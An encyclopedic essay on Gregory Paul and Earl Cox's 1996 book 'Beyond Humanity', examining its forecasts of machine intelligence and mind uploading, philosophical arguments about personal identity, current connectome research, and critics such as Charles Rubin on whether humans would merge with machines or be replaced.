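# "Beyond Humanity" by Gregory Paul and Earl Cox: mind transfer, immortality and the end of biological humans

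## The book, its authors and its forecast

*Beyond Humanity: CyberEvolution and Future Minds* is a 1996 book by Gregory S. Paul, an American palaeontologist and dinosaur illustrator, and Earl D. Cox, a software company founder and author on fuzzy logic (reasoning with degrees of truth). Paul and Cox argue that machines will surpass human intelligence and that people will be able to survive by moving their minds into machines. These are separate claims, because a machine could outthink every human without containing a human mind, and could in principle hold a person's mind without being any cleverer than that person was. Paul and Cox connect the claims through what they call cyberevolution, the continuation of evolution by technology, in which intelligence passes from living bodies to machines.

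Charles River Media, of Rockland, Massachusetts, published the book in October 1996. It seems to have come out late, since the blurb on the books.org listing for Paul and Cox's *Beyond Humanity* still gives a date of March 1996. Open Library's catalogue record, *Beyond humanity* (1996), lists 487 pages, eleven of them references, and a Library of Congress classification of artificial intelligence. To reach more readers, the publisher suggested that shops also shelve it under general science, general computing and religion.

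### Two authors, one text

Paul came to the subject from paleontology. According to the author note on the Goodreads page for *Beyond Humanity*, he is a freelance researcher best known for his detailed drawings and his work on theropods, the two-legged and mostly meat-eating dinosaurs, and has more recently taken up sociology and theology. In 1996 his publisher called him an evolutionary biologist, cited his earlier book *Predatory Dinosaurs of the World*, and pointed out that the makers of the film *Jurassic Park* had used his art, but mentioned no background in computing or brain science.

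Cox brought the computing expertise to the book. In his profile on the self-publishing site Blurb, he describes himself as the founder and president, since 1972, of three software companies that apply machine intelligence to optimization problems. One of their tools is fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the room is warm" can be 0.7 true instead of just true or false. Another is the genetic algorithm, a program that varies a set of trial solutions, keeps the better ones and repeats the process. According to the publisher's biography, Cox also ran a firm called the Metus Systems Group, and his clients included American Express, Motorola and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Cox calls *Beyond Humanity* a multiple award winner but does not name the awards.

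Paul and Cox write as "we", and the critic Charles Rubin, who quotes them in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* in The New Atlantis, credits his quotations to both men. Attributing the passages on evolution to Paul alone, or those on computers to Cox alone, would require another source.

In practice it matters more to distinguish the authors' words from their publisher's. Charles River Media issued a press release on 12 November 1996, which a reader named Enigl (1996), in *Reverse Engineering of God*, forwarded by email the same day. The release reprints two short paragraphs by the authors from the first chapter, "Down the Yellow Brick Road", below bullet points written as advertising. In these, the publisher promises "the replacement of human intelligence by cyber-intelligence", probably within the lifetimes of many people then living, describes brains "down loaded into receptacles",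 and advertises an irreverent look at the future of religion. The bullet points are probably a fair guide to the book's themes, since a publisher has little reason to misdescribe its own book. But they are a poor guide to its wording, so an argument that depends on the word "replacement" needs support from the text itself. Rubin's essay provides some by quoting several further sentences by Paul and Cox.

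### Three technologies and an evolutionary change

Paul and Cox begin their forecast, in the first chapter, with three fields they see advancing very rapidly: computing power, the number of elementary operations a machine can perform per second; neuroscience, the study of how nerve cells and their connections produce perception, memory and thought; and nanotechnology, the building of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. Together, they write, these will produce "the most significant evolutionary developments since the origin of life itself".

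The forecast depends on the three working together, and the two paragraphs in the press release do not explain how they would. Rubin gives a fuller argument, but he assembles it from a group of writers, so it shows only the kind of argument Paul and Cox were making. It runs roughly like this. The brain is an electrochemical machine with an enormous but finite number of connections. Because it obeys the laws of physics, researchers can in principle understand and duplicate all its functions. Computers already operate far faster than the brain and will soon match its capacity to store and process information, at which point engineers can build machines that respond as people do. Meanwhile, brain imaging improves until it can map an individual brain connection by connection, and engineers reproduce that map in hardware and software. The result is two kinds of machine mind, one that engineers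 design and one that they copy from a particular person.

In that chain, nanotechnology appears only at the end, when the new intelligence uses it to rebuild the world atom by atom. Other writers of the time gave it an earlier role. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, published in *Scientific American* two years before *Beyond Humanity*, the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994) wrote that people would eventually use nanotechnology to replace their brains entirely. The sentence from Paul and Cox's first chapter is compatible with either role.

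Paul and Cox maintain that the mind and conscious thought are "exclusively natural and physical in origin and nature", so people can come to understand the underlying processes and replicate them. This is physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, with no soul or other non-physical part. Their forecast depends on this premise, because if minds were something more than brains, faster computers and better brain maps would not be enough to put a mind into a machine. Paul and Cox want to replicate the mind to achieve personal immortality, which requires a further argument that has its own difficulties.

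The bookseller Schweitzer Online's description of *Beyond Humanity* (1996) presents the comparison with the origin of life in terms of Darwin, who recognised the power of evolutionary change but failed to see how deeply, or how soon, the evolution of science and technology would alter human minds. The comparison is easiest to defend as a point about materials. Every earlier step, from the first cells to the human brain, took place in living tissue that reproduces itself, and moving intelligence into machines would be the first step outside that tissue.

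"Evolution" changes its meaning somewhat along the way, because natural selection works on blind variation, whereas engineers choose their designs. The best-known work on these questions at the time was by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he observed that an ordinary animal species could not suddenly adopt silicon neurons, but a species that engineers its own future might. He thought Darwinian selection still had a role, because designers see only dimly ahead and selection weeds out their mistakes.

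Paul and Cox describe the result in ecological terms. In the longest passage that Rubin quotes, "a better and more competitive organism" crowds humans out of their niche on Earth. Yet Paul and Cox insist that only humanity's "physical existence as a biological life form" ends.

### Mind transfer, merger and replacement

Mind transfer means reproducing the workings of a person's brain in a machine, with the aim that the person lives on there. Whether the person would live on is disputed, since on some views even a machine that reproduced the workings perfectly could be somebody else. Writers today usually call the procedure uploading. In the 1990s many called it downloading, the word that Paul and Cox's publisher used and that the journal article *The Transhuman Age* applies to Moravec's proposals. The same article traces the idea to Arthur C. Clarke, who in 1956 imagined a world whose people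 had learned to analyse and store the information that defines a particular human being.

Merger means that existing people become machine minds, or join with them, and so continue to exist, while replacement means that machines take the place of humans, who do not continue in them. An outside observer might be unable to tell which had happened, since either could leave a planet full of machines and empty of biological humans. Paul and Cox's talk of a crowded niche suggests replacement, but their assurance that humanity survives the loss of its biological form suggests merger.

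### Between Moravec and Kurzweil

The main themes of *Beyond Humanity* were already in print when it appeared. Moravec had published *Mind Children* in 1988. Tom Easton (1999) later summarized that book's message in *The Reference Library*, his book column for the science fiction magazine *Analog*. According to his summary, it would be possible within about fifty years to transfer human minds into computers, machine intelligence might replace biological intelligence, and mind transfer would offer true immortality. The title *Mind Children* expresses Moravec's view that robots are children of our minds, and that these children matter most because our minds make us most distinctively human.

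Moravec's next book took eleven years to appear. In *Moravec's Mind Age* (1997), Easton recalls that he received the manuscript a couple of years earlier, wrote his review, and shelved it when Bantam cancelled the book. Oxford University Press published a successor, *Robot*, which Easton reviewed in 1999 in much the same words. Paul and Cox's book came out during those eleven years. Easton reviewed it too, in the May 1997 issue of *Analog*, according to an index entry for his *Beyond Humanity*.

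The inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, with a list of predictions and their dates. He wrote that by about 2020 a $1,000 personal computer would match the human brain in speed and memory, and that by 2029 machines would routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. A reviewer in F&SF, another science fiction magazine, reported that Kurzweil expected most people to have made the leap into "virtual immortality" by 2099.

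The most useful forecast to compare with *Beyond Humanity* is one Moravec published in February 1995, because it is close in date and he explained his reasoning in numbers. He started from the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. Computer vision programs that do similar work, such as detecting edges and motion, would need about a billion calculations a second to equal it. From this he estimated that emulating a whole brain would take the power of a million personal computers of the day. Machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. At that rate it would improve a millionfold in forty years, and a single personal computer would have enough power to emulate a brain by about 2035.

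Moravec then divided the road into four generations of general-purpose robots. He measured their processing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

| Period | Processing power (MIPS) | Moravec's comparison | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | General-purpose perception, handling of objects and movement |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning by reward and punishment |
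| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Modelling the world and rehearsing actions in simulation |
| 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasoning about the simulated world |

First-generation robots would follow their programs rigidly and repeat their errors. An owner could slowly train a second-generation robot with "good!" and "bad!". A third-generation robot would practise a task in its internal simulation before trying it, and could learn by watching someone else. A fourth-generation robot, told that the bath is running, would foresee the overflow and go to turn off the tap. Moravec expected robots then to design their own successors and to surpass humanity in mind and body by about 2045. A 1990s headline preserved by Elon University gave 2040 as the year robots would become as smart as people. Moravec also expected that around 2050 most humans would live in comfortable retirement on taxes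 from robot industries. After 2100, in his account, some former humans, rebuilt as machines, would spread through the solar system alongside robot companies that had outlived their owners.

*Beyond Humanity* and Moravec give compatible timings. The book's publisher places the change within the lifetimes of many people alive in 1996, which could mean the 2040s, though the phrase is too loose to check decade by decade. They differ more over the route. Paul and Cox give neuroscience as much weight as computing power, whereas Moravec expected direct imitation of nervous systems to progress slowly, partly because examining working brains was so tedious. He allowed that new instruments might change this, but he favored robotics, which would add abilities to machines a few at a time, retracing the evolution of animal minds. His caution points to a weakness in the convergence forecast. By 1996 computing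 had decades of measured exponential growth behind it, but neither brain mapping nor nanotechnology had a comparable record to extrapolate.

The disagreement matters more for mind transfer than for machine intelligence. If Moravec was right about robotics, machines could overtake people without anyone learning to read an individual brain. Paul and Cox's first claim would then come true decades before their second, or without it. In Moravec's own timetable, human-level robots arrive without mind transfer. He thinks some people may later choose to become machines, piece by piece, as their brains begin to fail. Paul and Cox, by contrast, present replicating the human mind as the purpose from their first chapter.

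## Moving a mind into a machine to escape death

Paul and Cox move from physicalism to personal immortality in two sentences of their first chapter. In the second, from the passage Enigl forwarded, they add that the mind's fundamental processes are knowable and that people can replicate them "for the purposes of personal immortality". Spelled out, their argument has four steps.

1. The human mind is natural and physical in origin and nature.
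2. People can eventually find out how anything natural and physical works.
3. What people understand in this way, they can replicate.
4. By replicating a person's mind, they can make that person immortal.

The first three steps do not establish the fourth. Suppose a woman called Ruth is dying. Those steps suggest that engineers could one day build a replica of her mind, but Ruth escapes death only if the replica is Ruth. That is a further premise, which physicalism does not imply. Two physicalists could agree on every fact about Ruth's brain and the machine, and still disagree over whether she had survived or had died and left a very good copy.

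The second step treats two kinds of knowledge as one. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* distinguishes learning how the parts of a brain function from scanning the state of one particular brain. Paul and Cox write about "fundamental processes", which are much the same in everyone. But Ruth's memories are stored in the particular state of her brain, so a scientist could fully understand how memory works without knowing anything she remembers.

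The philosopher Eric Steinhart (2012), in *Digital Theology*, set out a fuller argument that keeps these steps apart. The reconstruction is his own, based mainly on Moravec and Kurzweil, and he cites *Beyond Humanity* only once, for its vision of a technological utopia. His argument is still a good test of Paul and Cox's because it states the premises they leave out. He first argues that computers will be able to realise minds, meaning that a mind could exist in the workings of a computer as it now does in those of a brain. He then argues that people will be able to transfer a particular mind into a computer.

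### Could a computer have a mind?

The first stage of the argument is that if computing power keeps growing, some computers will eventually process more information than a human body does. Any computer that powerful can realise a mind, so computers that can do this will probably exist.

One objection is that growth in technology follows an S-shaped curve and will flatten out before computers reach the human level. Some enthusiasts reply that growth will stay exponential, but Steinhart doubts this because physics limits all information processing. His more modest reply is that the curve only has to pass the human level before it flattens. Developments since 2012 support this reply. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe test simulations on large clusters of graphics chips that approach the scale of the human brain, though with much simplified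 neurons. They write that the main hardware limits for mammal-sized brains are now memory and the links between chips, rather than raw speed.

The premise that a powerful enough computer can realise a mind is harder to defend. Steinhart considers two objections. The first is that minds are supernatural. He replies with physicalism, citing the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which physicalists outnumbered their opponents by two to one. In the 2020 survey, which had a much wider pool, 52% favoured physicalism and 32% rejected it. The second objection is vitalism, the view that minds depend on a special property of living chemistry. Steinhart replies with functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of. He points out that vitalists have never offered a testable example of their special property, and that a computer could also be made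 of organic material.

Paul and Cox's argument passes over an objection that doesn't depend on souls or vital forces. In John Searle's Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for matching symbols to produce sensible answers in Chinese. Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding. In 2020, 67% of the philosophers who answered the question agreed that the room does not understand Chinese, and 18% thought it does. Agreeing with Searle about the room doesn't commit them to denying that machines could ever have minds, and 39% accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 27% rejected it. But a philosopher can accept Paul and Cox's physicalism and still doubt substrate independence, the claim that the same mind could run on different materials. If that claim is false, engineers might replicate everything a brain does and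 still not have replicated a mind.

### Could anyone copy a particular mind?

Steinhart's second stage concerns what he calls transference technologies, the tools that move information from a natural body into a computer. If they keep improving, he argues, they will one day be able to transfer a person's "mind-file", a complete record of how that person's body processes information. He describes two methods. Engineers could take a generic computerised brain and tune it with biographical data until it matched the original, or they could map the original brain synapse by synapse and build from the map. (A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another.)

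The biographical method looks much weaker than the other, because a diary holds too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. They call such a model a simulation because it matches a person's outputs without reproducing the causes inside the brain. An emulation has to reproduce those causes, so it would either retrieve the memory or report that it was gone.

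Mapping could in principle capture that state, but at present it destroys the brain. Researchers preserve the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram is called a connectome. Neural activity must be recorded in living animals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The table combines their survey with later work on flies.

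| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped to the synapse | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | Whole nervous system, in about ten datasets | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
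| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | Tiny regions, in clinical patients |

Efforts to map complete nervous systems have so far reached the fruit fly. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (2025), Berg, Beckett and colleagues mapped all 166,691 neurons they could trace in one male's brain and nerve cord. Seven microscopes ran for 13 months, and proofreading took about 44 person-years. Even so, they could assign both ends to a proofread neuron for only 40% of the synaptic connections they detected. At the same effort per neuron, proofreading a mouse brain would take some 18,000 person-years and a human brain about 23 million. Better software is quickly reducing that work, although mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

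The best evidence on how much a wiring diagram captures comes from Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They turned the connectome of a female fly into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons, took every setting from an earlier published model, and trained nothing. They then connected the network to a simulated body through two fixed, hand-written rules, one for the senses and one for the legs. The virtual fly found its way around obstacles to 95% of the odour sources. It reached only 18% when they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of links, and 2% when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off. This suggests that much of the behaviour depends on the pattern of wiring, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to copy a mind from its wiring diagram. However,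 Minnick and colleagues caution that their rules do part of the steering, and that only seven of the 15 nerve pathways they tested separately behaved as their criteria required.

The model was least accurate in the circuits for smell and memory. In a real fly, 5 to 10% of the neurons in the main memory centre respond to a given odour. In the model, 68% responded, whichever odour it was, and many kept firing with no odour at all. As a result, when Minnick and colleagues simulated punishment, the simulated fly learned to avoid the odour even if it had been absent during the punishment. The model learned normally only after they reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its strength. The map also leaves out electrical synapses, the chemicals that change how a circuit behaves, and the brain's spontaneous activity. The experiment tested things that any fly can do, but not whether the model remembered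 anything this particular fly had learned, as mind transfer would require.

After the male fly's connectome was released in 2026, many videos appeared of virtual flies playing the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined those whose code he could find. Most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and the *Beat Saber* fly had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. "We have not uploaded flies", he wrote. The roundworm's first connectome dates from 1986, yet according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, modellers repeatedly had to fill in missing biology with invented values. One early attempt used machine learning to find values that made a simulated worm react to a poke as a real one would, but a model built this way can match the worm's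 behaviour without reproducing the biology that causes it.

In 2012 Steinhart judged the premise of mind transfer uncertain because there was so little past data to extrapolate from, but more data is available now. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The companion summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 a neuron by 2030, which would bring the total below $100 billion. The research roadmap *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts a coarse model of a mouse brain within five years and one of a primate brain at ten years, though a coarse model would presumably lose whatever an individual mouse had learned.

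Mapping a brain's structure is also easier than recording its activity. Researchers can study dead tissue under a microscope for years, but not a living brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect full recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Anyone who wanted to emulate Ruth would therefore have to infer her neurons' behavior from their structure alone, which nobody yet knows how to do.

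### Would the copy be the same person?

Suppose engineers solve all of this. Steinhart's last premise is that if they transfer the mind-file of a person's original body to an artificial one, the artificial body is the same person. Moravec had already defended a view of this kind, which he called pattern identity, in *Mind Children*. He argued that the essence of a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, whatever machinery supports them. He wrote, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." The two sentences from Paul and Cox contain no such theory, though their conclusion depends on this one or another that would support it.

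On the rival view, called bodily identity, a person is a particular living body and lasts only as long as it does. The physicist Mark Gubrud, writing on the *New Atlantis* blog Futurisms, holds that each of us is a single body, continuous from birth to death, and that no deeper fact makes us the same person over time.

If a clinic sliced up and scanned Ruth's brain, as researchers do with a fly's, and then ran an emulation of it, the emulation would have her memories, ask after her children and be sure that it was Ruth. It would be right under pattern identity, because her pattern continues. Under bodily identity, Ruth would have died in the scanner, and the machine would be a new person with false beliefs about its past.

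If the clinic's scanner were harmless, it would collect the same data and start the same emulation, with the same first thoughts, but Ruth would also wake up in the next room, still dying. Under bodily identity, the woman in the bed is Ruth and the machine isn't. Pattern identity has a problem here, because both of them have the pattern. If both are the same person as yesterday's Ruth, then by ordinary logic they are the same person as each other, yet one can die on Friday while the other lives on.

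A defender of pattern identity could accept that Ruth is now in two places, but this is unlikely to console the Ruth in the bed. The defender could instead add a rule that the original takes priority for as long as it exists. Then the machine would be Ruth after the first scan but not after the second, although its state is exactly the same both times and the only difference is what happened to a body in another room. Gubrud had such additions in mind when he complained in a 2003 paper that defenders of mind transfer can avoid absurdity only with "arbitrary rules".

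Steinhart treats mind transfer as equivalent to the philosopher Derek Parfit's teleporter, which takes a traveller apart on Earth and rebuilds them from new matter on Mars. Parfit suggested a third answer. He held that what matters in survival is that someone carries on the person's memories, intentions and character, even if that someone is not the same person, and that two people can do this as well as one. This position is consistent and may be the best one open to supporters of mind transfer, but it changes what they can offer. Ruth would get a successor who remembers being her, and she would have to be persuaded that this is about as good as not dying.

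Moravec tried to make the transfer feel less like copying by doing it gradually. In the procedure that Gubrud describes, a robot surgeon models a few neurons at a time, checks that the model predicts their firing, and then lets it replace them. The patient stays awake and notices nothing, and by the end the skull is empty and the mind is running in the machine. Gubrud replies that failing to notice a change does not prove that one has survived it, since a person killed by a sudden explosion notices nothing either. The procedure also does not solve the duplicate problem, because it produces software that could be run twice.

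Gubrud also argues, as does the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, that "pattern" is just a new name for the soul. He points out that information has no known existence apart from some physical thing that carries it. Moravec can agree, because a song also exists only in performances, recordings and scores, and we can say that two bands played the same song without believing in anything nonphysical. But the comparison creates another problem for pattern identity, because a song can have any number of performances at once, while a person apparently can't exist in more than one place at a time.

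The view that a person's identity depends on their body also has difficulties. In *From Carbon to Silicon*, a thesis defending survival by upload, Taveira (2025) imagines a crash victim who must choose between a brain scan, which a supercomputer would use to run a new body, and a risky transplant of the brain into another body. Most people would probably say that a transplant patient goes where the brain goes. If that is right, the rest of the body is not essential. And if the brain matters because it carries the patient's memories and character, a defender of mind transfer will ask why something else could not carry them.

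In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 1,000 philosophers answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54% accepted or leaned toward the view that this is death, 27.5% that it is survival, and 18% gave some other answer. Opinion on the teleporter was much more evenly split, with 40% for death and 35% for survival. Steinhart treats the two cases as the same in principle, but many philosophers evidently do not, perhaps because the teleporter rebuilds a living brain and the upload replaces it with a computer. Votes don't settle the question, and far more philosophers answered the teleporter question than the uploading one, but a majority of those who answered the uploading question rejected or leaned against Paul and Cox's unstated assumption that a person would survive the process.

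Charles Rubin, in The New Atlantis, raises a different objection, which applies even if a perfect copy would be the same person. The machine self would soon stop being a copy. It would think far faster, which would change its sense of time. It would also have new senses and never need to forget anything, and its abilities and interests would move far from those of the embodied person it came from. Rubin compares it to an adult looking at a baby photograph, who remembers nothing of that time and has to take other people's word for who the baby is. He concludes that such a life could well be "the death of the self, not the immortality of the self".

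His comparison partly undermines his objection, since we don't treat a baby's growing up as a death. A person can seemingly survive large changes if they come slowly enough and each stage grows out of the last. The objection also applies more to enhancement than to transfer. It would mostly not apply to an emulation that ran at human speed, had a simulated body and forgot things as people normally do. But that emulation would still have many of the limits people hoped to leave behind with their bodies, and removing more of those limits would weaken its claim to be the person who was scanned.

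### How long would a machine mind last?

Even if the emulation is Ruth, that alone does not make her immortal, though it would certainly improve her chances of survival. A brain exists in only one copy, so when it fails there is nothing to restore it from. Engineers could move an emulation to new hardware before the old wore out, check it for errors, and keep copies in several places. According to Gubrud, this was the original attraction of the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, when people thought of "downloading" mainly as a way to keep a backup that doctors could restore to a cloned body after an accident.

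Suppose three sites each hold a copy of Ruth's mind, each site has a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and engineers replace lost copies at the end of the year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three copies in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, and Ruth would have an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years. In practice the risks would not be independent, because a war, a software fault, a malicious intruder or the bankruptcy of the company that ran the sites could destroy every copy at once.

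With any fixed yearly risk of death, even one in a million, the chance of surviving *t* years approaches zero as *t* grows, so Ruth would eventually die. She would have some chance of living forever only if the yearly risk kept falling fast enough for all the future risks to add up to a finite total. That would take endless improvement and an endless supply of energy. "Immortality" in Paul and Cox's sense is better understood as a very long life with no built-in limit.

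Backups also bring back the question of identity, because a backup is a deliberate duplicate. If the running emulation is destroyed and engineers start last month's copy, a believer in pattern identity can say that Ruth has lost a month. Someone who doubted that the first emulation was Ruth has no more reason to believe that the second one is. Gubrud quotes Moravec as saying that he survives if the *process* is preserved, while Rubin's version says *pattern*. A stored file preserves the pattern, but no process is running. By Gubrud's wording, Ruth does not exist while she is only a file, and she survives only if somebody decides to start her again.

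## Whether humans merge with machines or are replaced

Rubin opens his essay in The New Atlantis with a passage by Paul and Cox. They predict that people will find their niche on Earth "crowded out by a better and more competitive organism", but add that this is "not the end of humanity", because only its biological form will disappear. They call the present a brief interlude between a long age of low-tech humanity and an age of "human beings transcended".

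A niche is the role a species fills in its environment, together with the resources it needs there. One species crowds out another when both need the same resources and one is better at getting them. This requires a winner and a loser, and here biological humans are the losers. The consolation is true only if the winners are also human in some sense, as a butterfly is the same animal as the caterpillar it used to be. But because they are the same animal, we wouldn't say that the butterfly crowded out the caterpillar.

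The publisher's release that Enigl forwarded has a similar tension. In one bullet point the publisher announces the "replacement of human intelligence by cyber-intelligence", and in another it promises "the ultimate Internet", a "direct co-mingling of human consciousness" in computer systems. Co-mingling goes further than mind transfer. Ruth's mind could run in a machine and stay as private as it was in her skull, but mingled minds would share thoughts or memories, and it might become hard to say how many people there were. Because the release is advertising copy, it can't establish which outcome Paul and Cox expected.

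### Three outcomes

Machines could take over the human niche in at least three ways, which differ in what happens to the people alive at the time.

| Outcome | Who continues | Is it "not the end of humanity"? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone transfers | Everyone | Yes |
| Some transfer, and machines outcompete the rest | Only those who transfer | Yes for humanity, no for the people left behind |
| Machines succeed humans, and nobody transfers | No existing person | Only if machines that engineers designed count as human |

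The first two rows assume that a transferred mind is the same person, as pattern identity implies. Even if that is true, the second outcome could be very bad for most people. If eight billion people are alive and one in a hundred transfers, 80 million continue as machines and 7.92 billion do not. Humanity would survive, as it would survive a plague that killed 99% of people, but those left behind would not get the *personal* immortality that Paul and Cox offer.

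Their passage fits this second outcome best, because it describes both a population that loses and a humanity that survives. It could also fit the third if Paul and Cox, like Moravec, thought of robots as humanity's children. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, quotes Moravec in 1987 looking forward to machines that would call themselves our descendants and that people could be proud of. But having descendants does not make anyone immortal, so the third outcome would not fulfil the book's main promise.

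Rubin quotes nothing from Paul and Cox about people who refuse transfer or cannot get it. Nineteen years later, writing without Cox, Paul came close to the question in *What Will AI's Think About Old-Fashioned Human Minds?* (2015). He argued that if conscious machines are possible, somebody will build them and they will take over the planet whether people like it or not. He expected laws against the technology to fail, and compared it to airplanes, which nobody could build in 1901 and hobbyists now build in garages. He thought human minds could avoid becoming "uselessly obsolete" by uploading. He told readers not to fear enslavement, because people are too inefficient for clever robots to bother exploiting. Because the takeover happens regardless and uploading is a way to join the machines, the essay describes the second outcome, or the third if the technology for uploading arrives too late.

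Biological humans might also survive without running the world. In the extinction story Rubin reconstructs, some possibly live on in zoos or reservations. Interalia Magazine's *Cyborgs v 'holdout humans'* predicts a gentler outcome, in which humanity will probably split into several species, and some people will refuse enhancement on principle and take pride in being "normal".

### Rubin's case against helping a successor

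Rubin calls Paul, Cox, Moravec and Kurzweil "extinctionists", his own critical label for writers who welcome the end of biological humanity. Even if machines would win an evolutionary contest, he sees no reason in evolutionary theory why people must help them. He also asks why a species would develop the ability to guide evolution if it gained nothing from doing so, and thinks the machines should at least have to prove their superiority. As an example of another response, he cites Samuel Butler's nineteenth-century novel *Erewhon*, in which people destroy most of their machines to preserve their humanity. He also objects to ranking species by intelligence alone, because it is only one human quality among many.

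The objection is sound, but it applies only to someone who recommends the change. In the crowding passage, Paul and Cox forecast humanity's defeat, which doesn't mean they want it. The objection has more force against Paul's 2015 essay, because there he thinks artificial superminds are a good idea. He argues this partly on the grounds that species come and go, so keeping humans much as they are would be a "static conservation project". But past extinctions are no reason to welcome another, and doctors also resist a natural process when they treat infections. Paul has other reasons that don't depend on evolution. He writes that disease has killed about half of the roughly 100 billion children ever born, and that the biosphere could recover if intelligence left its billions of human bodies. These are serious harms, but vaccines and conservation reduce them without replacing anyone.

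Rubin also asks who "we" are when Kurzweil writes that "we will be software". He is partly raising the familiar doubt about whether a person survives the transfer. But he also wonders whether these writers have a Chinese peasant or an African tribesman in mind, or whether such people are irrelevant to their future. In Paul and Cox's passage, the "we" who lose the niche are all biological humans, but the humanity that survives could be a small part of them. Even a perfect theory of personal identity would not settle who gets access.

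Even if everyone had access to the new life, it might not be good by human standards. Rubin imagines a distant, lemur-like human ancestor, which could not have pictured a good human life and would react to our world with fear and confusion. He thinks we probably share far more with that animal than our machine descendants would with us. Some people reply that old brain structures persist in humans, so human traits might persist in machines. Rubin answers that evolution builds haphazardly on whatever is already there, while minds that design themselves can discard what they dislike. They might even lose interest in immortality, which people want because their bodies die. He would not count on them to revive the dead or to be kind, because curiosity, love and compassion are human motives.

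If the successors' motives are so hard to know, Rubin has little basis for suggesting that they would treat people as prey rather than as parents. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for the optimists, because they recommend an irreversible change and need some reason to think it would turn out well. But the lemur comparison is strongest for machines that have spent a long time redesigning themselves. If mind transfer works, a new emulation of Ruth would start with her values, even if it later changed.

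### Could minds and values matter more than biology?

A defender of Paul and Cox could argue that most people, if asked what they value in humanity, would probably mention the people they love, the work they hope somebody will finish, and kindness or curiosity, rather than cells or DNA. If machines carried all this forward, the end of biological bodies might be a loss, but perhaps a bearable one.

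This reply is powerful, but it combines the survival of particular minds with the survival of human values, and one can happen without the other. Particular minds continue only if particular people transfer, but values can continue without any transfer if engineers build machines that care about what people care about, much as parents can pass their values to an adopted child. Uploading a tyrant would preserve a human mind but very little that most people want to preserve. So someone who cares mainly about values might prefer kind machines that had never been people to a world of uploaded tyrants.

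Moravec's account of life after transfer is a hard test for both kinds. It appears in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*. Suppose Ruth turns up a speed control and thinks a thousand times faster. A cup that takes half a second to hit the floor now gives her about eight minutes to decide whether to catch it. To avoid crippling boredom, she edits her own program so that boredom sets in later. Her thoughts then become so involved that she needs more short-term memory. She also needs more long-term memory, because each calendar month feels like 83 years. She still cannot hold everything civilization is learning, and other minds have better skills than hers, so she swaps parts of her mind for parts of theirs. Eventually she remembers mostly other people's experiences, and ideas of life, death and identity "lose their present meaning".

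This takes co-mingling to its limit, though the details are Moravec's, not Paul and Cox's. Rubin quotes a blunter passage in which Moravec admits that uploaded people "must die bit by bit" to keep up with their competitors. Moravec writes there that the main benefit of mind transfer is to "temporarily coddle the sensibility and sentimentality of individual humans".

Moravec concluded in another piece that it made "no ultimate difference" whether machines carried on alone or together with transferred people. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) forwarded part of the piece to an email discussion in *Moravec article available*. Moravec reasoned that competition gradually reshapes anything that survives, and that lineages that start from different points can end up alike, as in convergent evolution. Even if people merged with machines, competition would presumably wear away their human values along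 with their human memories.

But two histories with the same ending can differ greatly in value. By Moravec's reasoning, it also makes no ultimate difference whether a child dies at eight or lives to eighty. People alive at the time might live for thousands of years if they merged with machines, but might not live on at all if machines replaced them.

In a reply to *Moravec article available*, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) also questioned the premise. Some species have barely changed in hundreds of millions of years and others are less than a million years old, so competition evidently does not force every lineage to change at the same rate. He thought minds that refused to change might find a niche, though they would stagnate. Minds that chose to change might become as unrecognizable to themselves as Moravec expected, but at least they would have chosen their own path.

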